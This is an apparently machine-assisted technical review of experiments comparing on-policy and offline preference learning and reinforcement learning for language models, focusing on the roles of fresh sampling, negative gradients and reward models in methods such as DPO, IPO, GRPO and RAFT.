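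The threshold of 35 varied with the training recipe, so it may not hold for large models. If it did, a response with probability 1 in 10,000 on every prompt would need about 350,000 samples to reach it. Any single prompt needs fewer samples of its own, because prompts share the model's parameters and successes on one puzzle can improve responses to another. In one run, no RL sample used the switch for one type of obstacle, yet the model's preference for switching there rose by 93 percentage points.

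*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* also describes a threshold for on-policy DPO: the first batch must be large enough, relative to how poorly the initial policy covers the best policy, for later batches to improve on it. Fresh sampling should therefore help little when good responses are already common, more when they are uncommon, and little again when they are so rare that samples miss them.

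Experiments with preference data show some sign of the last part of this pattern. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train models on either stored UltraFeedback responses or the model's own, with the same ranking model labelling both. Zephyr, which began with a win rate of 8%, gained 12.7 points from stored pairs and 5.6 from its own. After a first round on stored pairs, a second round added 12.5 points with its own responses and 3.0 with stored ones. Phi-2, which began at 6%, got slightly worse when it trained on its own responses first. The change in Zephyr's results suggests that the first round on stored data made better responses more likely, although a low initial win rate doesn't prove that good responses were rare.

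### Whether reinforcement learning raises rare correct answers

Researchers have recently studied whether RL can make rare correct responses common on problems with checkable answers. Nearly all of this work uses GRPO or a related method, so it involves both fresh sampling and negative gradients.

If the only correct response has probability 1 in 10,000, the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective with $\beta = 0.1$ raises that to 69%. The obstacle is then sampling the response in the first place, not the KL penalty. But if another correct response starts at 10%, the rare one remains 1,000 times less likely than the other. Tajwar and colleagues' claim concerns the first case, while much of the evidence concerns the second.

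He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, studied the second case using formal proofs, which a program can check. They ranked the correct proofs of each theorem by their probability before training. GRPO usually increased the probability of the most likely proofs, but almost never that of the least likely. The trained model proved more theorems than the original when each had a few attempts per theorem, but fewer when each had hundreds.

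Their remedy reduces the reward of a correct proof by up to a quarter if it is likelier than the others in its group. In a group of 32 with 31 correct proofs, the likeliest one then gets about 0.75, below the group's mean of about 0.84, so its coefficient becomes negative. As the softmax calculation predicts, pushing down a likely response helps to spread probability out, even though the response in this case is correct. He and colleagues counted how many of 9,600 training problems each method solved with 32 attempts:

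| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No training | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO, two passes over each batch | 8,008 |
| Reduced reward for likely proofs | 8,023 |
| Both changes | 8,065 |

The last three rows also used a stronger KL penalty, so the changes in reward and passes don't account for the whole difference from ordinary GRPO.

*SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) instead changes the target, replacing the reference policy in the KL penalty with $q \cdot \pi_{\text{ref}}$, where the best version of $q$ favours points at which the model is unsure how to continue. On three mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy was 22.7% before training, 26.6% with GRPO and 28.4% with SAGE. With 256 attempts per problem, the figures were 70.8%, 71.4% and 72.9%, differences small enough to be partly noise. Proof by contradiction appeared in 0.7% of the original model's correct solutions to AIME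 problems, 0.8% of GRPO's and 3.3% of SAGE's, according to a keyword search. GRPO's fresh samples and negative coefficients therefore barely changed how often the model used this rare strategy.

In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL on the same questions, with at least 1,024 attempts per question in their main comparisons. On a set of dice puzzles, the original model solved none in one attempt and 48% in 1,024, while the trained model solved 18% in one attempt and all of them in 32. RL had therefore made some very rare correct answers fairly common, perhaps because practice on easier puzzles carried over. But across all the benchmarks, one trained model solved 48 questions that the original never solved and failed to solve 175 that the original did.

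Supervised training can be better than RL at expanding the set of problems a model can solve. When Wu and colleagues started from the same model and dataset, supervised training maintained or increased the number of questions solved within 256 attempts on all six benchmarks, while a variant of GRPO reduced it on four. In *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026), RL rarely fixed errors on physics problems that the original model never solved in 64 attempts. A warm-up added 33.1 points. In it, the model wrote solutions with the right formula supplied, then was trained to produce them without the formula. These results favour the explanation that training needs a positive example to show where probability should concentrate.

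### Measuring where the good responses are

Tajwar and colleagues propose measuring the condition as a divergence between the reference policy and $\exp(r)$, where $r$ is the true reward. They built the condition into their artificial tasks but only inferred it for real preferences. A developer can check for it more directly in several ways, though each can miss some cases.

One way to measure how likely good responses already are is to draw many samples from the reference policy, find the best with a reward model, and compare its log-probability with those of the others. This method misses good responses that the policy never samples. The probability of one exact text is also a poor measure of how common good responses are. A 200-token response with an average token probability of 0.8 has a total probability of about $4 \times 10^{-20}$, yet its many equally good paraphrases could together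 make up a tenth of the policy's output.

Dividing log-probability by length makes long and short responses comparable, but it can hide a single very unlikely token. If 99 tokens have probability 0.95 and one has 0.0001, the geometric mean is still about 0.87 per token. *Clear Preferences Leave Traces* (2025) applies this measure to UltraFeedback pairs, using Llama 3 8B as the reference policy, and selects pairs with a large absolute gap between the two responses. Testing the condition would require knowing which response was likelier.

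Scoring good responses from another model avoids the sampling problem. Wu and colleagues did this with solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. On AIME 2024 questions that neither the original nor the trained model could solve, the original model's perplexity was 1.82 on R1's solutions and 8.76 on Claude's. The original model had learned from R1's outputs, so part of the difference is probably due to familiar style rather than easier reasoning.

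Plotting the success rate against the number of samples measures how likely good responses are as a group, which is closer to what matters for training. But with few samples, a problem the model can solve may look impossible. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) calculates that a problem with a 5% success rate yields no successes in 8 attempts 66% of the time, and none in 32 attempts 19% of the time. Even 8,192 straight failures show only, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 3.7 in 10,000. With that many samples, checking errors also matter. If a checker accepts one wrong answer in 10,000, a problem the model can't solve has a 56% chance of appearing solved within 8,192 attempts.

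Chat responses have no clear line between success and failure, so a developer must choose one. A natural choice is to count a sample as a success if the reward model scores it higher than the stored chosen response. The developer could then group prompts by how often the reference policy's samples succeed, and train on each group with and without the negative term. This would test the claim on real preferences, but the result would depend on the reward model, which may be least reliable on the unusual responses that matter most here.

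## Experiments that keep the loss fixed and change the source of the responses

A matched-loss experiment trains two models with the same contrastive loss, one on stored pairs of responses and the other on pairs it generates as it trains. Only the source of the responses differs between them, whereas a comparison of PPO with DPO also changes the loss.

Because both runs have a negative gradient, this design can show that a negative gradient alone isn't enough to match on-policy training, but it can't rule out that the negative gradient still contributes when the responses are on-policy. Suppose offline DPO scores 60 and online DPO scores 70. Online training without the negative gradient might score 69 or 52, and the matched-loss comparison would give the same result either way.

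### Online and offline IPO

Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on human judgements, then used it instead of human judges to relabel every stored pair of responses. The offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these pairs with IPO. The online runs used the same pairs to train a separate 770-million-parameter preference model, which ranked the responses the policy wrote during training. The four datasets covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chat Arena, a site where users compare chatbots.

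A policy can gain reward by drifting further from the reference policy, so they compared win rates at equal KL divergence from it. The golden model judged each policy's responses against those of a policy trained online using the golden model itself. The online runs used one fixed group of settings and 4,000 updates. For the offline runs, they tried several learning rates and penalty strengths, and up to 20,000 updates, which gave offline training more chances to do well.

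Win rates rose and then fell as the policies drifted, because both methods eventually exploited errors in what they had learned about preferences. At most distances the online policies won more often. Their best win rate was higher on all four datasets, by a larger margin for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two. Larger policies, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

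### Replaying the online data in a different order

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training outperforms offline training simply because it uses more varied responses. They saved every pair from an online run, with its label, and trained a new policy on the saved data. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run almost exactly, since the same updates start from the same model. They then trained on the same pairs in shuffled order, with the same labels and loss. The shuffled run did little better than ordinary offline training on every dataset except Chat Arena, where it came close to the online result.

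Fully shuffling 4,000 steps of data moves a pair an average of about 1,300 steps from where the policy wrote it. The policy therefore trains on many pairs long before it would have written anything similar. Win rates fell only when the shuffling was substantial. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that DPO with responses refreshed only periodically did about as well as fully online DPO. But there is a limit to how off-policy the responses can be. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), which studies RL rather than preference pairs, raising the number of updates per batch from 4 to 16 lowered average accuracy for every algorithm tested.

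Training on better responses didn't help either. Tang and colleagues generated both responses in every pair with the final online policy, which won most of its contests, and labelled the pairs with the golden model. Offline IPO on these pairs barely improved on the SFT model. Pairing the final policy's responses with those of a policy from step 800 was also ineffective. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked much better.

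A small example suggests why. Suppose that the SFT model gives a poor answer A a probability of 0.90, a good answer B 0.09 and an excellent answer C 0.01. A strong policy writes only B and C, so the stored pairs all prefer C to B. With a separate logit for each answer and IPO's target margin of 5, training raises C's logit by 2.5 and lowers B's by 2.5:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
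| After IPO on pairs of B and C | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| After imitating the chosen response | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The contrastive loss reaches its minimum while the model still gives the poor answer, A, 87% of the time, because no pair contains A. Imitating C lowers A's probability because the probabilities must sum to one. An online run would avoid the problem by sampling A early and reducing its probability.

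### The same test without a negative gradient

Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with best-of-two fine-tuning, which trains only on the better response in each pair and so has no negative gradient. Online training still beat offline training on two of the three datasets. On Chat Arena there was little difference, and offline training did slightly better at larger KL divergences. Because fresh responses helped on the other two datasets without a negative gradient, their benefit can't come entirely from making negative gradients more effective.

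With best-of-two, the shuffled run roughly matched the online run, whereas with IPO it mostly fell well short. This suggests that stale pairs harm a contrastive loss more than a positive-only one. The example above is consistent with this. A contrastive loss fixes only the margin, so the policy that training reaches can depend on the order of the data. The order matters less in supervised training, which specifies where the probability should go.

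The evidence for the interaction is suggestive at best. Best-of-two was compared only over the range of KL divergence it reached. If that range was narrower than IPO's, the policy changed less during the run and the shuffled pairs were less stale. The appendix tests different amounts of shuffling but doesn't repeat the test for best-of-two, so no curve shows that the positive-only loss tolerates more shuffling.

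With IPO, the gap between the online and shuffled runs shrank on two of three datasets as the policy grew, so the interaction may be strongest in small models. But Tang and colleagues also cut the batch size and number of updates for the larger policies to save computation, which could have made the shuffled data less stale.

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) found a similar interaction in image generation. Averaged over five measures, DPO on images from the current model beat the original model in 75% of comparisons, while DPO on stored images beat it in 65%. Supervised training on the preferred images worked better with the stored images, which were of higher quality. Supervised training needs good examples because the model imitates them, whereas a contrastive loss seems to need examples close to what the model currently produces.

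Tang and colleagues attribute part of the overall gap to a "pathology" of contrastive losses, because all their IPO policies made the stored chosen responses less likely, and the offline policies did so the most. On this account, the negative gradient partly causes the offline deficit, which is nearly the reverse of the hypothesis that it explains the on-policy gain.

### Online and offline DPO

Swamy and colleagues ran a similar comparison with DPO on Reddit summarisation, using Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They initialised the reward model from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy, gave it one extra linear layer and trained it on the same human preference pairs. Offline and online DPO used the same hyperparameters and number of updates. GPT-4o judged the summaries, and online DPO scored about 10 to 12 percentage points higher. The gap stayed roughly constant when they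 trained on smaller fractions of the preference data.

For their "online" DPO, the starting policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. The policy didn't write new summaries as it changed, so both datasets were offline by the definitions used here. The starting policy had written only one of them. The gap of 10 to 12 points therefore didn't require continual sampling. It could come from responses closer to the starting policy, from the reward model's labels, or from a larger contrast between the best and worst of 25.

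Swamy and colleagues considered six explanations for the gap:

| Explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Fresh samples are valuable in themselves | Sampling adds no information about human preferences |
| Offline methods stay less close to the reference policy | The gap remained with the same regulariser on both sides |
| More samples make optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the online data barely raised the win rate |
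| Reward models can use more varied data | A further online round still helped when all the data came from the SFT policy |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses | They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones |
| Judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one | The gap almost vanished on two tasks designed to remove this difference |

The argument against the first explanation is weaker than it looks, because extra samples can help an optimiser even when they add no information. The experiment meant to rule out this benefit added more prompts but didn't refresh the responses as the policy changed.

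In the fourth row, the SFT policy wrote the pairs for both kinds of training, and GPT-4o labelled the offline ones. One round of online DPO from the SFT model then did only about as well as offline DPO, so most of the first-round advantage disappeared once the stored responses came from the starting policy. But when the offline-trained policy wrote new summaries and the reward model ranked them, another round of DPO improved it further. This second gain is better evidence for refreshing the responses than the first-round advantage.

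### The reward model as an explanation

Swamy and colleagues favour the last explanation in the table, which they call a *generation–verification gap*. If the reward model learns a simple rule for recognising good summaries, training against it restricts the search to policies that are optimal for some simple rule. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy.

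They then tested two tasks on which judging should be no easier than writing. The first asked for two-word summaries. The second kept the usual length but replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, which scores overlap with a human-written reference summary. A perfect judge for this task would need to know the reference, and could then write the best summary by copying it. Adding an online round to offline DPO improved the result by about one point on the first task and not at all on the second. A second pass of offline training did slightly improve the ROUGE-L score, so there was still room to improve.

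These results fit the hypothesis, but better coverage could also explain the smaller gap with two-word summaries. Such short summaries leave far fewer possible responses, so stored pairs can cover most of what the policy might write. The ROUGE-L result is harder to explain by coverage, because its stored pairs came from the SFT policy, as they did in the GPT-4o experiment, where the extra online round helped.

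Tang and colleagues' shuffled replay is hard to reconcile with a pure reward-model explanation, because most of the gap remained even though the data included every label that the preference model had given the online policy. They also found that preference models classified pairs better than policies did, but that offline policies with higher classification accuracy didn't write better responses. The latter finding doesn't refute Swamy and colleagues, whose claim is about the benefit of training on the reward model's judgements, not the policy's own accuracy as a judge.

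Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, measured how much the reward model contributes without new responses. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on a dialogue dataset, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model standing in for human judges. Their iterative DPO ran for three rounds, and in each round the current policy wrote eight responses to a third of the prompts. Their alternative, DP3O, kept the stored pairs but replaced the label "chosen" with a blend of that label and a learned reward model's estimate of the probability that the response was better. In the notation used earlier, the shared weight on the two responses changes from $\sigma(-\beta M)$ to

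$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\hat p - \sigma(\beta M)$$

where $\hat p$ is the reward model's probability and $\alpha$ sets how much of the original label to keep. If $\hat p = 0.7$ and $\alpha = 0$, the push on the rejected response stops when the policy also gives the chosen response a 70% chance of winning, and reverses beyond that.

They also randomly flipped some of the labels to see how each method coped with bad preference data. The figures are average win rates:

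| Method | No labels flipped (%) | 30% flipped (%) | 45% flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| Iterative DPO, third round | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

With clean labels, DP3O closed about half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO. All three methods use a contrastive loss, and DP3O uses no new responses, so it achieved this gain without fresh sampling or adding a negative gradient. Softer labels alone don't seem to explain the gain, because two methods that softened every label by the same amount scored below ordinary DPO. Fresh sampling may contribute to the other half of the gap.

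Zhang and colleagues also trained a policy and a reward model, both built on the same network, on random labels. The policy memorised the labels, while the reward model stayed at chance. The policy's greater flexibility may therefore make it more likely to fit noise in a small preference dataset, which agrees with Swamy and colleagues' account. But iterative DPO depends on the reward model being right. When 45% of the labels were wrong, iterative DPO's win rate fell with each round, from 19.3% to 12.8% to 11.3%, even though it used fresh responses and a negative gradient throughout.

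### Replications with the reward model on both sides

If the same reward model labels both the stored and the fresh pairs, it can't account for the gap between offline and on-policy training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* includes such a test on Reddit summarisation with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. The on-policy run used newly generated and labelled pairs in each of five rounds, while the offline run made five passes over the pairs from the first round. Averaged over five runs of each, the offline model stopped improving after its first pass and then got worse, while the on-policy model kept improving.

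This comparison removes the differences in labeller and initial responses that complicate Swamy and colleagues' result. The remaining difference is that the offline model saw the same pairs five times while the on-policy model saw new pairs each round, so some of the offline decline could be overfitting. Drawing new responses from the original model in every round would separate the effect of new pairs from the effect of sampling them from the improved policy.

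The same study compared three losses on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Preference distillation trains on the reward model's probabilities instead of a winner and a loser. REBEL fits the policy's margin to the difference in reward with a squared error. All three can push down the worse response. The model began with a length-corrected win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2:

| Loss | Offline (%) | On-policy (%) | Gap |
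|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, three passes or rounds | 41.3 | 45.4 | 4.2 |
| Preference distillation, three passes or rounds | 36.5 | 44.0 | 7.5 |
| REBEL, five passes or rounds | 33.9 | 42.9 | 9.1 |

Offline DPO achieved about 70% of on-policy DPO's gain. Without the length correction, the gap between them was only 2.4 points, which could be due to chance on this benchmark. The other two losses gained much less from offline training, so having a negative gradient doesn't determine how well a loss works with stale data. REBEL's design partly explains its larger gap, because on-policy REBEL measures drift from the previous round's model and can therefore move further from the original each round. But preference distillation kept the original reference policy and still had a larger gap than DPO.

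On-policy training doesn't always do better than offline training when the loss is the same. Sun and colleagues found with Zephyr that stored pairs can be better at the start of training. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, compared offline and online DPO using the same reward model. Offline DPO improved by about 0.6 points and kept the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of its starting score. The study attributes online DPO's failure to a feedback loop, in which the policy kept producing responses that the reward model overrated, then trained on the reward model's mistaken rankings.

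## Experiments that remove the negative gradient from on-policy training

The matched-loss experiments do not show how much the negative gradient contributes when responses are sampled from the current policy. The complementary test keeps this sampling but drops the updates on bad responses. If the hypothesis is right, this should remove most of the on-policy gain.

A negative gradient could speed up learning, raise the model's final accuracy, or keep its responses varied. Measuring accuracy at only one point in training isn't enough to distinguish faster learning from higher final accuracy, and it doesn't show how varied the responses are.

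Most of these experiments use mathematics problems, where a program marks each answer right or wrong, so the wrong answers are easy to identify and remove. The usual positive-only method is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains only on the right answers, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes.

### Training on right or wrong answers alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained one copy of a model only on its right answers and another only on its wrong ones. Both copies kept sampling as they trained. The main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the training problems came from MATH, and the tests allowed up to 256 attempts per problem. The table gives pass@k, the percentage of problems solved within $k$ attempts:

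| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 8 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 | AMC23, k = 1 | AMC23, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 89.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Positive-only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
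| Negative-only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |

With one attempt per problem, removing the negative gradient did not lower the average score. Positive-only training and GRPO both averaged 49.4% over the three benchmarks, up from 36.8% before training. Negative-only training averaged 48.9%, although it never directly raised the probability of a correct answer.

The difference appears when the models get more attempts at each problem. On MATH, the positive-only model fell behind the original model by the fourth attempt and was 5.7 points behind by the 256th. The negative-only model never fell behind, but its lead on MATH was gone by 128 attempts, so it mostly preserved the original model's range. Its lead on AIME at 256 attempts amounts to two problems out of 30.

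The entropy of the models' token choices on test questions followed the same order. It dropped quickly under positive-only training, stayed close to its original level under negative-only training, and fell gradually under PPO and GRPO. PPO and GRPO also used a small KL penalty, which the other two runs lacked, so the comparison between positive-only and negative-only training is less confounded.

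The second model, Qwen3-4B, gave a different result for single attempts. Zhu and colleagues trained it with its "thinking" mode off, so it did not reason at length before answering. Positive-only training did not improve it. Negative-only training reached 94.0% on MATH and GRPO reached 93.9%, close to the original model's 94.5% with thinking on. The researchers suggest that positive-only training reinforces the model's dominant style, even when the model has a better one.

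### Why the two halves behave so differently

Zhu and colleagues explain the results through the softmax. When training lowers the probability of a token in a wrong answer, the softmax shifts that probability to alternatives that were already plausible under the model. They add that the probability of an almost certain token barely changes, which protects ordinary grammar and wording. Once the model stops making mistakes on a problem, negative-only training on that problem no longer changes the model.

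In their formula, the push on a sampled token's logit is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so pushes on rare tokens would be tiny. But the loss they trained with divides by the token's probability at sampling time, which still equals $p$ on the first update after sampling, so the push on that update is $1-p$. For a wrong token with probability 0.01, the push is 0.99 instead of 0.0099. The argument about alternatives and near-certain tokens still holds after this correction.

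This doesn't fully explain the contrast between positive-only and negative-only training. Positive-only training gives right and wrong answers coefficients of 1 and 0, and negative-only training gives them 0 and −1. These are the coefficients left after subtracting a baseline of 0 or 1, respectively, from the reward. By the zero-mean identity, the two methods therefore have the same expected update on each prompt when every response is sampled from the current policy. The difference has to come from finite samples and from the several updates that Zhu and colleagues made on each batch.

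When a model always solves a problem, using one method 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, positive-only training reinforces whichever method the model samples. These uninformative updates cancel on average, but in a finite run one method can gain an early lead and displace the other. Chung and colleagues found the same early commitment in bandits with a low baseline. Negative-only training makes no updates on this problem, but it keeps making uninformative updates on problems the model never solves, where positive-only training makes none.

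*EntroPIC* (2025) states as a formal result that, with binary rewards, positive-only training lowers entropy and negative-only training raises it. On a single prompt, the exact average updates from the two methods point in the same direction, so they can't produce this contrast. The result must therefore depend on finite samples or further approximations.

Zhu and colleagues also found that the performance of negative-only training declined over hundreds of updates. To address this, they used Weighted-REINFORCE, which also trains on correct answers but multiplies their reward by 0.1. Apart from the step size, this is equivalent to using a baseline of about 0.91. Weighted-REINFORCE scored 76.6% on MATH with one attempt and 96.7% with 256, and its performance did not decline in the same way.

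### Fast starts and early plateaus

RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) is a form of on-policy best-of-N that keeps every right answer. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared it with RL methods on a pool of about 860,000 problems, with four answers per problem. They also built RAFT++, which adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping but still ignores wrong answers. The figures are average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks:

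| Method | Negative gradient | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama 3.2 3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE, rewards of +1 and −1 | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 48.8 | – |

RAFT++ achieved 99% of GRPO's gain on the Qwen model and 95% on the Llama model, far more than the hypothesis predicts. On the Qwen model, adding the ratio and clipping to plain RAFT raised the score by 3.8 points, while adding the negative gradient, the step from RAFT++ to GRPO, raised it by 0.2. Anyone comparing only plain RAFT with GRPO would have attributed all four points to the negative gradient.

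RAFT++ also learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 rounds, and GRPO eventually overtook it. The slowdown came as RAFT++'s entropy settled at a low level, and Xiong and colleagues infer that the model had stopped producing varied solutions it could learn from.

They tested this by loosening the clipping. Ordinary clipping stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by 20% since sampling, and the looser version allowed 28%. On the Llama model, this kept entropy steadier and improved RAFT++ later in training. The change added no negative gradient, so at least part of the benefit of training on wrong answers seems to come from preserving entropy, which a developer can also do in other ways.

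The greedy accuracy of Zhu and colleagues' positive-only model also rose quickly and then levelled off. So on these mathematics tasks, the negative gradient if anything slows early learning, but it helps later by delaying the plateau.

### Prompts with no right answer

Plain REINFORCE did worse than RAFT++ on both models, despite using every response. Xiong and colleagues traced the problem to prompts on which all four answers were wrong. With rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline, every answer to such a prompt gets a coefficient of −1, so the update lowers the probability of all four without indicating a better answer. Dropping these prompts improved REINFORCE on the Llama model more than any other single change. Dropping prompts with only right answers did little. Dropping both kinds gave 56.4% on the Qwen model and 28.5% on the Llama model, about the same as GRPO.

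They conclude that GRPO's main advantage over REINFORCE is that prompts whose sampled responses are all wrong don't affect the update, because their coefficients are zero. Subtracting each prompt's mean reward also makes those coefficients zero, yet adding mean subtraction to REINFORCE did not increase reward and moved the model further from its starting point, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion. Dropping prompts may also have changed something else, such as the effective step size.

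Negative-only training also uses prompts for which every sampled answer is wrong, and it worked for Zhu and colleagues. Such prompts were probably rarer in their runs, because their main model could already solve most MATH problems before training and they sampled eight answers per prompt instead of four. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, four sampled answers will all be wrong 41% of the time, and eight will all be wrong 17% of the time.

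Penalising a whole response because its final answer is wrong is also crude. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate stored solutions by the reasoning model R1. The model scored 52.8% on AIME 2024 after training on 19,000 solutions with right answers, and still scored 41.7% after training on 19,000 with wrong answers to the same problems. Many of the wrong solutions contained sound steps and self-corrections, which a uniform negative coefficient penalises along with the errors.

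### When right answers are not enough

Results on other models are less favourable to positive-only training. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated both halves of Zhu and colleagues' experiment on three models. They compared them with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses right and wrong answers:

| Model | Positive-only | Negative-only |
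|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improved, but less than DAPO | Improved, but less than DAPO |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Fell sharply, then recovered by guessing answers without reasoning | Fluctuated, and eventually produced garbled text |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Got worse | Got worse |

The entries describe reward during training. On the third model, only the combination improved steadily. Negative-only training earned that model less reward than positive-only training but led to better results on validation problems. Even on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, negative-only training only matched DAPO at 32 attempts, so Tang, Zhan and colleagues consider its benefit for pass@k specific to certain models.

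They also varied the weights on right and wrong answers when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. More weight on right answers made training reward rise faster and entropy fall, while more weight on wrong answers had the opposite effect. Validation accuracy was highest when right answers had half the weight of wrong ones, compared with a tenth in Weighted-REINFORCE.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, came closer to deleting a single term. Their method, negative-aware fine-tuning, starts from the fact that a model's answers to a problem are a mixture of right and wrong ones. Knowing the success rate $r$ and the distribution of right answers, one can obtain the distribution of wrong answers by subtraction. The method trains by maximum likelihood on both, and the loss for a wrong answer is

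$$-\log\frac{1 - r\,\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}}{1-r}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the answer. Minimising this loss pushes the wrong answer down. At the start of an update its coefficient is $-r/(1-r)$, against +1 for a right answer, so a mistake counts for 1 on a problem the model solves half the time and for 9 on one it solves 90% of the time. With suitable weights on the prompts, the strictly on-policy update is identical to GRPO's.

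Without the wrong-answer term, the method reduces to ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues found that the full method did significantly better than this on Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and matched or beat GRPO. They attribute most of the gap between supervised training and RL to the lack of negative feedback. But their loss doesn't clip updates on right answers, which makes the positive-only version more like RAFT than RAFT++. In Xiong and colleagues' runs on the Qwen model, that difference accounted for most of RAFT's deficit.

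*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) reports a larger gap. It trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 73 counting puzzles and tested it on 300 others. Fine-tuning on right answers sampled once from the original model gave 66.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 67.3%. Three rounds of fresh sampling raised this to 70.1%, and GRPO reached 77.8%. Fresh sampling without a negative gradient therefore closed about 30% of the gap between one-time sampling and GRPO. The other 70% can't all be credited to the negative gradient, because GRPO also refreshed its samples 300 times, drew more of them and used a higher learning rate. The fine-tuning data were also mostly answers to easy puzzles, while most of GRPO's gain came on hard ones.

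GRPO did not widen the range of puzzles the model could solve. With 64 attempts, the original model solved 98.0% of a 100-puzzle subset and the GRPO models about 96%.

The evidence that the negative gradient raises final accuracy therefore depends on the model and on the strength of the positive-only baseline. There is stronger evidence that it preserves diversity, since positive-only training narrowed the outputs in all three studies that tracked entropy.

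### Negative updates that ignore correctness

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, included negative-only training in a comparison on Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking off. The averages cover 90 competition problems:

| Training | Single-sample accuracy (%) | Pass@32 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 31.1 |
| GRPO | 24.8 | 54.4 |
| Negative-only | 24.1 | 58.9 |
| OPSA | 35.8 | 65.6 |

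Negative-only training again nearly matched GRPO with one attempt per problem and did better with many, though with 32 attempts it solved only four more problems than GRPO. The experiment did not include a positive-only run.

OPSA (on-policy self-adaptation) is the stranger result because it uses no rewards. In each response, it pushes down the probabilities of the 20% of tokens that were least likely under the model, whether or not the answer was right. The push is stronger where the model was more uncertain. If OPSA pushed down every sampled token, the pushes would cancel out on average, but selecting tokens by their probability prevents this. In an earlier test with a fixed coefficient, pushing these tokens down steadily improved accuracy, while pushing them up made the model collapse into garbled text within 40 steps.

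This is the best evidence so far for the mode-seeking mechanism. Lowering the probability of unlikely tokens concentrates probability on likely ones, and in this experiment that alone raised accuracy. Tang, Zhan and colleagues saw the same effect on entropy. Strengthening the penalty on particular tokens in wrong answers lowered entropy when the tokens were unlikely and raised it when they were likely, as the softmax calculation predicts.

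OPSA's gain may largely reflect abilities the model already had. The model's responses to AIME 2024 problems grew from about 4,500 to 23,000 tokens with training, and its score of 35.8% is close to the 35.2% that the untrained model gets with thinking on. But OPSA also raised the AIME 2024 score of Olmo 3 7B Instruct, which has no thinking mode, from 54.5% to 61.9%. OPSA had lower entropy but higher pass@32 than GRPO or negative-only training, so total entropy is an imperfect measure of useful diversity. Ding and Zhang argue that useful diversity comes from keeping several options open at the few points where the reasoning can branch.

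### From checkable answers to preferences

These results carry over only partly to preference training. Zhu and colleagues point out that a reward model's scores are used to judge a response relative to the others in its batch, so the same response can get a positive coefficient in one batch and a negative one in another. A positive-only method that keeps the best of several responses will also reinforce a poor response if the rest are worse, whereas RAFT on mathematics can skip a problem when none of the sampled answers is correct. Pass@256 also matters less for chatbot users who see only one reply.

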